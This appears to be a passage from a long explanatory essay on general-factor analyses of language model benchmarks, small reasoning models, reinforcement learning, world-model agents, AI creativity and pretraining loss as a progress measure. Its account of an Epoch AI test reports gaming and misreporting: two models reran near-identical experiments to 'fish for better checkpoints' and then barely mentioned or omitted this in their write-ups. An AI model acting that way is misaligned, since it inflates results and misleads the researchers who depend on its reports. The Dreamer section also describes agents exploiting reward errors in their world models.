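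They had expected four broad abilities below the general factor, as in CHC theory, but that factor model failed. One reason may be that they had sorted the tests by the abilities people use to answer them. They classed HellaSwag, which involves choosing the most plausible continuation of a short description, as a test of fluid reasoning. Its correlations with the other two fluid tests were only 0.45 and 0.58, while its correlations with the three knowledge tests were about 0.85. One question is about a woman trying to wash a dog that keeps running away. A person might have to work out what the dog will do next, but a language model may have read many descriptions of similar scenes.

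The factor is strong partly because the scores contained little chance error, which weakens correlations. Several tests had more than a thousand questions, and models don't get tired. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. Another reason is that all 12 tests were in text, with nothing like the jigsaws in the Wechsler battery. Even so, human verbal tests correlate with each other at only about 0.55 to 0.60.

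Later analyses have also found one dominant factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) examined 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. One factor explained 75 percent of the variance, and every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on it. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that one component explained almost 70 percent of the variance in a different collection of scores, although two smaller components were also larger than random data would produce.

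Creativity tests show the same pattern. *AGC-Bench* (2026) scored 83 models in six creative domains and found that one factor explained 81.5 percent of the variance. It still explained 76.8 percent after the researchers removed whatever the scores shared with a measure of fluid reasoning. The creativity factor is therefore unlikely to be only fluid reasoning, but the adjustment wasn't designed to remove the effects of a model's size or age.

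### How release dates can create a factor

Suppose companies release four models a year, and each model takes a geography benchmark and a programming benchmark. Each cell in this invented table gives the geography score first and the programming score second.

| Year | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 20, 20 | 20, 40 | 40, 20 | 40, 40 |
| 2024 | 50, 50 | 50, 70 | 70, 50 | 70, 70 |
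| 2025 | 80, 80 | 80, 100 | 100, 80 | 100, 100 |

Within any one year, scores on the two benchmarks are unrelated. In 2023, for example, the correlation is 0 because the two models that scored 20 in geography scored 20 and 40 in programming, and so did the two that scored 40 in geography.

Across all 12 models, however, the correlation between geography and programming scores is 0.86. Within each year, scores on each test have a variance of 100. The yearly averages of 30, 60 and 90 add 600, for a total of 700. The two scores rise together only because their yearly averages do, so the correlation is 600 ÷ 700. A first principal component would explain 93 percent of the variance, even though skill at geography is unrelated to skill at programming within a year.

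Similarly, if someone tested children of all ages together, shoe size would correlate with vocabulary, because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Spearman dealt with this by adjusting examination results for age. The equivalent for models is to subtract the average for each year, which in this example leaves no correlation.

### The rise and fall of the first component

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) made a similar adjustment to real scores. He collected results on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Fewer than half of the possible scores were available, so his main analysis used the 19 models that had scores on the same five benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition problems), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (advanced science). The first principal component explained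 90 percent of the variance.

Release date alone explained between 47 and 72 percent of the variance in each benchmark. When Krakauer subtracted a straight-line trend from every benchmark, the first component's share fell from 90 to 77 percent. All ten correlations were still positive, with an average of 0.71. So in these data the passage of time exaggerated the factor but didn't create it. (A straight line removes only steady progress. If models improved faster in some years than in others, part of the trend would still be there.)

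He also divided the models into four periods and analysed each one separately, this time without GPQA Diamond.

| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last period began with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a long series of steps before answering. Krakauer's explanation is that companies had all been building bigger models and training them on more text, and then began to specialise.

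The fall to 64 percent is only suggestive, because the last group has four models. If four models had random, unrelated scores on four benchmarks, the first component would still explain about 60 percent of the variance on average, because so few points tend to line up by chance. Krakauer acknowledges that the group is too small for a significance test. By then the best models were also close to full marks on some of the older benchmarks, which narrows the range of scores and so weakens correlations.

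The drop between the two middle periods is better evidence. On all five benchmarks, the share fell from 92 to 77 percent. Krakauer calls this real divergence between designs. He may be right, but he tested whether each period had a general factor, not whether the two shares differed by more than chance. With only seven models in each period, one unusual model can change the share a lot.

His claim that models gain in one ability at the expense of another is weaker. After he removed the first component from the five benchmarks, the ten remaining correlations averaged −0.24, and seven were negative. But the five benchmarks count almost equally in the component, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average. A model that is above its own average on some benchmarks has to be below it on others. With five benchmarks, this alone makes the average remaining correlation about −0.25,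 so the average gives no evidence of a trade-off. The pairs that stayed positive, including MATH with GPQA Diamond and GSM8K with HumanEval, may still mean something.

### Is the factor just size?

A model's size is its number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, size correlated 0.54 with the general factor, and the steepest gains came below about 10 billion parameters.

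Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor is a stand-in for model size. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 models from a later version of the Hugging Face leaderboard on 19 tasks, such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. One factor explained 72 percent of the variance the tasks shared. (Ilić and Gignac's 66 percent isn't comparable, because it is a share of all the variance.) Size explained about 47 percent of the differences between models on that factor.

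Kearns then built a model in which size influences several abilities and those abilities influence the scores. In this model, three factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41, 36 and 14 percent of the common variance. Kearns concludes that the original factor was "illusory".

Kearns's own figures don't support this. When Kearns subtracted the part of every score that size predicted, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size was therefore responsible for some of the positive manifold, but the remaining correlation is still about as high as the average between human mental tests. The dominant factor also split in an analysis that left size out and only rescaled the scores, stretching the differences near the top and bottom. This gave three factors with 41, 37 and 14 percent, almost the same as before, so the rescaling seems to have split the factor, and including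 size seems to have made little difference. Kearns's factors could also correlate with each other, in which case a general factor may reappear above them, as it did above Thurstone's primary abilities.

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analyzed how more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard answered individual questions from six benchmarks. They found a strong general factor and a smaller factor for each benchmark. The general factor rose with model size, and did so consistently after they adjusted for who had submitted each model and how the submitter had tuned it. They treat this factor as a real capability.

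Treating a model's size as a possible cause of its general ability is more reasonable than calling the general factor an illusion. Hours of practice predict how well people play the piano, but the skill is still real and distinct from the practice. Size is also an incomplete measure of scale, because two models with the same number of parameters may have trained on very different amounts of text. Such differences may explain some of the correlation that remained after Kearns controlled for size.

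### A strange population

Psychologists usually want a sample that represents a larger population, such as English children aged 11, but it is hard to say what population a leaderboard represents. Many of its entries are modified copies of a few base models, so 4,000 entries provide much less evidence than 4,000 unrelated people would. Companies may also release only the models that did well in private tests.

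Developers also know which benchmarks people care about. A well-funded company can prepare for all the popular ones, and its scores will rise together even if each benchmark needs separate work. Hardy and colleagues found that a model's source, meaning who submitted it and how they documented it, explained about 9 percent of the variance in scores, while its basic design explained about 4 percent. They suspect that the source matters because it reflects unrecorded differences in training.

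The largest samples also consist mainly of small, freely available models. Half of the models in Ilić and Gignac's study had 7 billion parameters or fewer. Hugging Face stopped accepting models for the later leaderboard in March 2025 because its benchmarks didn't test the reasoning and independent work that newer models could do. The best evidence for a general factor therefore comes from models far weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

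### What could cause the factor?

There are at least four possible explanations, and more than one may be true.

One possible explanation for a general factor is a shared mechanism. Nearly all language models have the same basic design, called a transformer. But a shared mechanism could produce the factor only if it worked better in some models than in others, and if that difference affected performance on many tasks.

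Differences in training data could also produce the factor. Some models are trained on more or better text than others, and a large collection of web pages covers history, law and biology together. A model trained on more of these pages will usually answer questions about all three subjects better, even if training on history doesn't improve its answers about biology.

The third explanation is scale, which overlaps with the first two because a bigger model might have better general mechanisms or might simply store more facts.

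Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by experiment because, unlike psychologists, they can build their test-takers. They could train many models of the same size on the same amount of text, but replace most of the chemistry with other material for half of them. If only the chemistry scores fell, the models' knowledge of different subjects would probably be separate, and scores would normally rise together because broad collections of text cover all the subjects. If scores in distant subjects fell as well, the subjects would have to share some process, or learning one would have to help with others. To test scale, researchers could vary the models' size and keep the text the same. A general factor that vanished among models of equal size and equal training would be due to scale. These experiments would be expensive because a factor analysis needs dozens of models, and preferably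 hundreds.

The last explanation is acquired achievement. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or only expertise, meaning skills that models learned in training and can't extend to new kinds of problems. To find out, researchers would need to test whether the models with the best benchmark scores also do best on problems that training can't have covered.

Haznitrama and colleagues came close to doing this. They gave ten models three tests adapted from neuropsychology, including puzzles like Raven's matrices. When the puzzles were images, the models' scores had almost no correlation (0.09) with their average on standard benchmarks. This could mean that the general factor leaves out fluid reasoning, but the image scores may partly measure how well a model processes images. Models generally did better on the text versions of the tests, whereas people found the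 matrix puzzles easier as pictures. With only ten models, a true correlation of 0.6 would also be hard to rule out. The combined score from all three tests correlated 0.86 with the benchmark average, as we would expect if the general factor included some reasoning.

### Which human explanations carry over?

A single cause of the kind Spearman proposed could exist in machines, and model size is one candidate. Size is known when the developer publishes it, whereas psychologists have never had a comparable number for people. But size explains only part of the general factor, and it doesn't show what larger models do better.

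Thomson's idea of bonds applies easily to AI models. A model may contain many small skills and facts, with each question drawing on some of them. Hardy and colleagues found links between individual questions from different benchmarks. Some of their more flexible statistical models still fitted well after they shuffled which question belonged to which benchmark. We would expect this if questions drew on overlapping sets of small skills, but similar wording or answer formats could also cause it.

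Mutualism could also apply to AI models, because their abilities grow during training. A model that learns early to follow long sentences might then learn more from the textbooks it sees later. The studies described here can't show whether this happens, because they tested only finished models. Researchers would have to test the same models at several points during training, as in the studies of children's vocabulary and reasoning.

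Early evidence suggests that some of the effects would be harmful, which mutualism allows for. In Burnell and colleagues' sample, models with extra training in following instructions were better at reasoning but worse at predicting text. Hardy and colleagues found that a similar kind of training was associated with much higher scores for following instructions but lower scores on a benchmark of "soft reasoning".

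Human biology and upbringing can't explain a general factor in AI models, because models don't have genes, childhood illnesses or good and bad schools, although a modified copy does inherit nearly everything from its base model. Finding a general factor in models doesn't show that the human one has the same cause.

People who only want to choose a model can do so without knowing what causes the factor, but they need more than an average score. Dhar and colleagues point out that two models can have the same average even if one fails only the hardest tasks and the other only trivial ones.

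## Can knowledge, reasoning and invention be separated in AI systems?

Knowledge, reasoning and invention can be only partly separated in AI systems. Developers can build a small model that excels at competition mathematics but knows relatively few facts. It still has to know many methods, and it learns them partly from larger models that know far more. Systems that train on simulated experience depend even more on knowledge, because they generate that experience with the same world model that stores what they have learned. Invention is harder to judge. AI systems have solved famous open problems, but two of them did badly when researchers asked them for a better way to train AI.

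### Karpathy's cognitive core

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, thinks language models memorize too much. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he said pretraining does two unrelated things, giving a model knowledge and making it intelligent. He would like to remove most of the knowledge and keep a "cognitive core", which would have the methods of thinking but look facts up. He guessed that a billion parameters might be enough for this core, when the best models had about a trillion.

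Karpathy's argument starts from how easily models memorise. A model can recite a random string after training on it once or twice, which no person could do. He thinks people benefit from having a poor memory because it makes them learn general patterns instead. Models can rely on recall, and he suspects this is why they do poorly on tasks unlike anything on the internet. He also notes that a model answers questions about a book much better with the chapter in its context window than from what it retains from training.

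Even Karpathy would leave some knowledge in the cognitive core, because a model that had to look everything up, he said, couldn't think in its head. The software engineer Goedecke likes the proposal, but his main doubt is that reasoning may need a lot of background knowledge. For example, a doctor can look up the symptoms of any disease, but has to think of the disease first. A cognitive core would need enough medical knowledge to work out what to search for and to recognise the answer.

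### A small model that reasons

The best evidence for the proposal comes from *VibeThinker-3B*, in which Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a model with 3 billion parameters. Their team at Sina Weibo, a Chinese social media company, trained it mainly for mathematics and programming. The table compares its percentage scores with those of four other models on AIME, an American contest for strong secondary-school mathematicians, and GPQA Diamond, the advanced science benchmark.

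| Model | Parameters | AIME 2026 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 84.0 | 76.2 |
| Phi4-Reasoning-Plus | 14 billion | 73.6 | 81.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | undisclosed | 91.7 | 91.9 |

VibeThinker-3B matches a model more than 200 times its size on the contest, but not on the science questions. It probably didn't succeed by memorising answers, because it also solved new programming problems. On contests from April and May 2026, 123 of its 128 first attempts passed every test.

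Xu and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that reasoning can be compressed but facts can't. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) explains why facts are hard to compress. Suppose a model has to give the year an obscure institution opened. If it can narrow the date to about 500 possible years, it still needs about 9 bits of information to pick the right one, since 2⁹ is 512. The model can't work out the year from other facts, so it must store those 9 bits, and another 9 for the next institution. By contrast, a single formula solves every quadratic equation.

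Extra thinking time also had different effects on the two tests. Xu and colleagues had the model attempt each problem 32 times, check the main claims in every attempt and choose the best-supported answer. This removed about half of the model's remaining errors on AIME but only 9 percent on GPQA Diamond. We would expect this difference if many of the GPQA Diamond errors came from missing facts.

But size can't fully explain VibeThinker-3B's score on the science questions. Qwen3.5-4B is nearly as small and scored six points higher, so VibeThinker-3B's score partly reflects what its developers trained it to do. Many GPQA Diamond questions also require several steps of reasoning, so the test doesn't measure memory alone.

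VibeThinker-3B is also a poor example of reasoning that developed without much knowledge. Xu and colleagues started from a model that another company had pretrained on text and code, then trained it on solutions written by stronger models, a method called distillation. Karpathy expected something like this in 2024, when he wrote that thinking is "entangled" with knowledge in the training data, so models would have to get larger before they could get smaller. Similarly, Rosemary Varley's patients could still do arithmetic after losing their language, but they had learned it through language.

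VibeThinker-3B took these tests without looking anything up, so its scores are evidence for only half of Karpathy's proposal. Support for the other half comes from Atlas, an 11-billion-parameter model that Gautier Izacard and colleagues built in 2022, which searches a collection of documents before it answers. After training on only 64 example questions, Atlas correctly answered 42 percent of a set of factual questions that people had typed into Google, 3 percentage points more than a 540-billion-parameter model without search. But most of those questions name the thing to look up. The doctor has to think of the right disease first, which is harder, and Atlas's score doesn't show that a small model can do that.

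### Which documents teach a model to reason?

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, traced models' answers back to their training data. They used two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 5 million documents from the text both were pretrained on. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as how tall the highest mountain is, and 40 simple mathematical questions involving two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line between two points, or linear equations.

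For each answer, Ruis and colleagues estimated the influence of every document, meaning how much more or less likely the answer would have become if that document had counted slightly more in training. Measuring this exactly would mean retraining the model without each document in turn, which would take far too long, so they used an approximation. They checked the approximation on a smaller scale by deleting the most influential documents from a model's later training data and retraining. Accuracy fell more than when they deleted documents at random.

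They then checked whether the 500 most influential documents for each question contained its answer. For factual questions, they found the answer 55 percent of the time with the smaller model and 30 percent with the larger. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4 percent and zero. But for all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 documents included some that gave the method, as either a formula or a program for calculating a slope. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, since the same formula works for any two points, whereas a page about Mount Everest helps with only one of the factual questions.

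The sample was a small part of the training data, so it might have missed rare documents that matter most for reasoning. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the sample contained documents with answers to many of the arithmetic steps, and those documents had little influence. Their tasks were also very easy, and a model might well depend more on particular documents when it attempts a research problem.

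If knowledge includes skills, these results show that reasoning depends more on knowing how to do things than on knowing facts. A cognitive core would therefore keep one kind of knowledge and discard the other. It might also be less unified than its name implies. Documents that helped with one kind of problem mostly didn't help with another, as we would expect if reasoning used many separate methods, rather like Thomson's bonds. The main sign of something more general was the unusually large influence of computer code on all three tasks.

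### Reasoning also helps with facts

Reasoning can help a model use facts it has stored, though it can't help with facts the model never stored. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) compared the same models with step-by-step reasoning switched on and off. With reasoning on, the models recalled facts that they failed to produce in many attempts without it, and weaker models gained the most. This may be because writing down related facts helps a model retrieve the right one, as going through the alphabet can help someone remember a name.

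The order in which a model learns things also matters. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) first trained models on abstract data from simple algorithmic tasks, then on ordinary language, code or mathematics. The first stage improved the later training. Mutualism predicts this kind of effect, in which one ability helps another to grow. The result is stronger evidence than a correlation between finished models because the experiment controlled the order of training. It also suggests that a model can acquire some of what it needs for reasoning before it knows any facts about the world.

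### Does reinforcement learning add reasoning?

Reinforcement learning made language models much better at mathematics, but it might only have made them more reliable at things they could already do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) tested this by comparing models trained this way with their base models, which had only been pretrained. The measure was pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

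Suppose a base model has a 5 percent chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt. Its pass@1 is 5 percent, but with 128 attempts it will almost certainly solve all ten. After reinforcement learning, it solves seven of the problems 90 percent of the time and never solves the other three. Its pass@1 has risen to 63 percent, while its pass@128 has fallen to 70 percent. The trained model is far more useful, but it can solve fewer of the problems.

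Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models solved more problems when *k* was small, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version did at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the base model's correct answers to 25 of the hardest school arithmetic problems it had solved and found at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of them. They concluded that reinforcement learning had drawn out reasoning that pretraining supplied, whereas distillation could add new reasoning from a teacher model.

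Others soon disputed this. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) argued that base models often reach right answers through wrong reasoning, and that trained models outperform them when only properly reasoned answers count. In *ProRL*, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. They reported that it could solve some problems that its base model failed, however many attempts the base model was given. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can go beyond the base model if it presents problems in a suitable order. So Yue and colleagues' finding seems to hold for short training of the kind they studied, but not for reinforcement learning in general.

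The distinction between drawing out an ability and adding one also blurs on long tasks. Suppose a proof has 200 steps and a base model gets each one right 90 percent of the time. It will complete the proof about once in 1.4 billion attempts. If training raises the success rate to 99.9 percent per step, the model will complete the proof 82 percent of the time. In one sense training added nothing, because every step was already within the base model's abilities, but in practice nobody could have got the whole proof out of the base model.

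### How Dreamer agents practise in imagination

Some AI systems learn by imagining in a fairly literal sense. Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced one called Dreamer in *Dream to Control* (2019), and later versions have learned to play Atari video games. Training alternates between three phases, which *Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Observations via World Models* (2024) sets out. In a racing game, they would work roughly like this:

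1. Dreamer learns a model of the world from its past games. The model compresses each screen into a short list of numbers, called a state, which might record the car's position and speed. It learns to predict the next state and the reward from the present state and an action such as steering left.
2. Dreamer starts from a state it really encountered and imagines what happens next. A part called the actor chooses an action, the world model predicts the result, and the actor chooses again. After a number of steps, another part, the critic, estimates the rewards still to come. Training then adjusts the actor so that its choices lead to higher imagined rewards.
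3. The improved actor plays the real game for a while. This provides new experience, and the first phase begins again.

Imagined practice takes little computation. According to *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), the second version, DreamerV2, could simulate 2,500 sequences at once on a single graphics chip because it predicts only the states and doesn't draw the screens. The world model stays fixed during this practice, so the actor can't increase its reward by changing the imagined rules of the game.

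Dreamer meets Amy Kind's two constraints on imagining meant to teach us something. Its imagined sequences begin from real situations and change only as the world model predicts. The world model is both Dreamer's knowledge of the game and its means of imagining, so deleting the knowledge would also end the imagining. After training, Dreamer can play without imagining further futures, but it still needs the model to interpret the screen.

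Mistakes in the world model can therefore ruin the practice. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains that errors accumulate over an imagined sequence and bias the decisions the agent learns from it. If each predicted step has a 2 percent chance of going wrong, about a quarter of imagined sequences will contain an error by the fifteenth step. A worse problem is model exploitation, in which training favours whatever actions the model rewards, even those it rewards by mistake. If the model wrongly predicts that hitting a certain wall earns points, the actor will practise hitting that wall.

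Playing the real game corrects this kind of error, because the car hits the wall and earns nothing. The opposite error may last much longer. If the model wrongly predicts that a shortcut leads to a crash, the actor will learn to avoid the shortcut, and Dreamer may never collect the experience that would correct the prediction. Similarly, people who are sure they dislike a food may never taste it and find out they were wrong.

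### Do language models have original ideas?

Language models do well on the tests of divergent thinking that psychologists give to people. In 2023 Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini asked 256 people and three chatbots for creative uses for everyday objects such as a rope and a candle. The chatbots' answers were better on average, although the best human ideas were as good or better. Today's models are much stronger than the ones in that study.

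However, this kind of test scores each answer separately. A chatbot that suggested the same clever use for a candle to everyone who asked would score well every time, but a million users would get only one idea between them. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that individual models repeat themselves and that different models give similar answers. In its best-known example, it reported that different models responded to a request for a metaphor involving time in only two main ways.

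Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined that example, and several methods of grouping the answers contradicted the claim of two clusters. They also objected that the original study had compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests. Any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe for soup, even if one compares time to a river and the other to a thief. Some extra similarity remained after they allowed for this, and they don't claim to have settled whether the hivemind is real. They found that changing the instructions reliably made the answers more varied.

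So part of the sameness is probably a default that users can change, and models may be capable of more variety than they usually show. Developers have had little reason to encourage variety. Karpathy told Patel that most tasks people want from models don't require it. Reinforcement learning may even reduce it, since Yue and colleagues found that training for correct answers narrowed the range of problems their models could solve.

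### Can AI invent a better way to train AI?

Inventing something that works is harder than thinking of a new use for a candle. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this by the research group Epoch AI. It gave two leading models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, 3,000 hours each on graphics chips, without internet access. Each had to invent a way of training language models that beat a strong existing method. Epoch then compared the results with a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Human researchers had described this technique in a recent paper, which neither Sol nor Fable 5 had seen.

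On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human technique's improvement. But it slowed training, and when Epoch allowed for the extra time, the figure fell to 15 percent. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also repeated nearly identical experiments and kept the best results, which makes a useless method look better through luck alone. Fable 5's notes described some of these runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them.

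The test measured more than invention. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper in training, yet they still fell short of its results. Fable 5.1 tried to use the human technique and gave up after several failed experiments. If a model can't make a method work when it already knows the idea, its failure to invent the method is weak evidence about its imagination. The comparison was also demanding because Epoch chose a published success, and many human researchers have probably used 3,000 hours of computing without finding anything worth publishing.

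Other evidence from this summer also suggested that AI had not yet sped up this kind of work. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examined seven long-running records of progress in efficiency, including the strength of the chess program Stockfish and the speed of training small AI models. As of August, none showed a clear acceleration, although mathematical discovery did. One of the seven has changed sharply since then. It tracks how quickly the work of multiplying two large *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers grows with their size, which decades of research had brought down to about *n* to the power 2.37. Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) that OpenAI published an AI-generated method in October that needs only *n* to the power 2.25, and in November released a proof that no method can do better.

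That method is an invention by any reasonable standard, and so are some of the ideas behind the year's other mathematical results, so Epoch's test doesn't show that AI systems can't invent. A better explanation for the difference is how much computation it takes to test an idea. Suppose that one idea in a thousand is good. If checking an idea takes almost no computation, a system that tries 3,000 has a 95 percent chance of finding a good one. If each idea needs a 30-hour experiment on a graphics chip, 3,000 hours are enough to test only 100 ideas, and the chance falls to about 10 percent. Chance variation in the results may then hide the good idea or make a bad one look good.

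This can't explain everything, since models have solved some research problems from a single prompt, without anyone sorting through thousands of attempts. The models may also have had more training in mathematics than in running experiments. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same models a training problem in which each experiment takes seconds and gives almost the same result every time. If the models still did badly, the difficulty of checking ideas would not be the main obstacle.

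### Separable in use, but not in learning

Abilities that work separately in a finished system may have depended on each other while it was learning. VibeThinker-3B can do contest mathematics with limited knowledge of science, but models with much broader knowledge wrote many of the solutions it learned from. Dreamer learns to play by imagining, although it can stop imagining once it has learned.

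Producing ideas and judging them can be separated more completely. A proof-checker can judge a proof without producing any ideas, and a model can produce ideas without being able to judge which ones are good. Methods and reasoning are the hardest to separate. Nobody has shown that a model can reason well without having learned methods, and it isn't clear how such a model would approach a problem.

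Someone may still train a strong reasoner from scratch on text that contains methods but few facts, without help from a larger model. The warm-up experiments are a small step in that direction. Success would show that the facts in today's training data are only a convenient source of methods, as Karpathy suspects. Failure would be harder to interpret, because researchers might just not have found the right text yet.

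## Can one number track the progress of AI?

One number can show roughly how fast AI is improving, as long as nobody has much to gain by manipulating it. But among the leading candidates, OpenAI's preferred measure shows a sudden acceleration in early 2026, while two indices that combine test results show none. These measures can differ because each leaves out something that makes AI systems capable.

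### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter turned their definition of intelligence, as success at achieving goals in many environments, into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its score.
- μ is an environment that some computer program could simulate, such as a maze or a game of chess. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. Σ adds up the results over every such environment.
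- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment.

Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that needs 10 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one that needs 20. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest hypothesis consistent with the evidence is best. Some weighting is necessary anyway, because the sum covers infinitely many environments and would otherwise grow without limit.

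The formula doesn't mention language, school subjects or anything else specific to humans, which makes it about the purest single measure anyone has proposed, but nobody can calculate it. To know that a program is the shortest, someone would have to rule out every shorter one, and there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will ever finish. Estimates can keep improving, but nobody can tell how far off they are. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as "only asymptotically computable" and presents a practical test that uses a sample of environments.

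The other main objection is that the ranking depends on the reference machine, meaning the computer and programming language in which we measure a program's length. Suppose there were only two environments, a maze and a market. Agent A earns 0.8 in the maze and 0.2 in the market, while agent B earns 0.4 and 1.0. On one machine, the program for the maze takes 3 bits and the one for the market takes 5, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. A scores 0.106 and B scores 0.081. On a machine with built-in commands for buying and selling, the market might take 3 bits and the maze 5. A then scores 0.050 and B scores 0.138, so B ranks above A.

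Including every environment doesn't remove the problem, because the choice of reference machine still determines how much each environment counts, as the points table does for events in a decathlon. Program lengths on two machines differ by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between them, but a difference of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that for any agent a computer can run, there is a reference machine on which it scores as close to the maximum as you like.

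Even with an agreed machine, the weights are open to question. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason to give simple environments more weight. This objection seems right if we want to know how useful an agent would be. Simulating a hospital ward takes a very long program, so skill at running a ward would add almost nothing to an agent's score.

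### Prediction as compression

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that companies can calculate and already do. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for pretraining loss, a language model's average error in predicting text that it hasn't seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate":

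1. Show the model the first three words and note its probability for "chocolate" as the next token (a word or piece of a word).
2. Take the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of 0.25 gives 1.39, and a probability of 1 would give 0.
3. Do the same for every token in the test text and average the results.

The average is the loss, also known as log-perplexity. Perplexity itself is *e* raised to that power.

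A good predictor is also a good compressor. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that someone who has the model can store a token of probability *p* in about −log₂ *p* bits, so a token the model expected with probability 0.25 takes 2 bits. Anyone with the same model can recover the exact text. Better predictions make the file smaller, so pretraining teaches a model to compress text.

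Pachocki thinks that most AI techniques merely harness the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on an enormous amount of data. Such training can produce intelligence because a model that can add will better predict the answer to a sum, and a model that can follow a program will better predict its next line. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that lower losses have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity, and that loss has remained useful while many benchmarks became obsolete.

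Loss is attractive partly because nobody has to list the abilities that count. But the choice of text still gives those abilities weights, sometimes odd ones. Suppose a proof of 10,000 tokens depends on one surprising token, and a better model raises that token's probability from one in a thousand to one in two. The model is now far more likely to find the crucial step, but its average loss on the proof falls by only 0.0006, which it could also achieve by predicting commas slightly better.

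Pachocki wants to use loss for safety as well as measurement. He proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would not cross until they had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Davidmanheim reprints the passage in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026). In it, Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, though he says he doesn't know what they will be. At a loss of 0.693 the perplexity is 2, so the model would be as uncertain about each token, on average, as someone guessing a coin toss.

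### A sevenfold acceleration?

OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code, which isn't on the internet for models to learn from. OpenAI had long used this measure internally. The notes *GPT 4.5* quote people at OpenAI joking that "a model is its monorepo loss", a monorepo being a single store for all of a company's code.

METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities and risks of AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Nine months of the new trend lower the loss by 0.117, compared with 0.088 for four years of the old one.

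METR's estimates of the multiple range from four to ten depending on how it fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that OpenAI admits its test sample is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Recent models may also have trained on more code, which would help them on a test made of code even if they were no better at anything else. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found some evidence against this concern, as losses on code, web pages and miscellaneous text were strongly correlated in 19 models that anyone can download.

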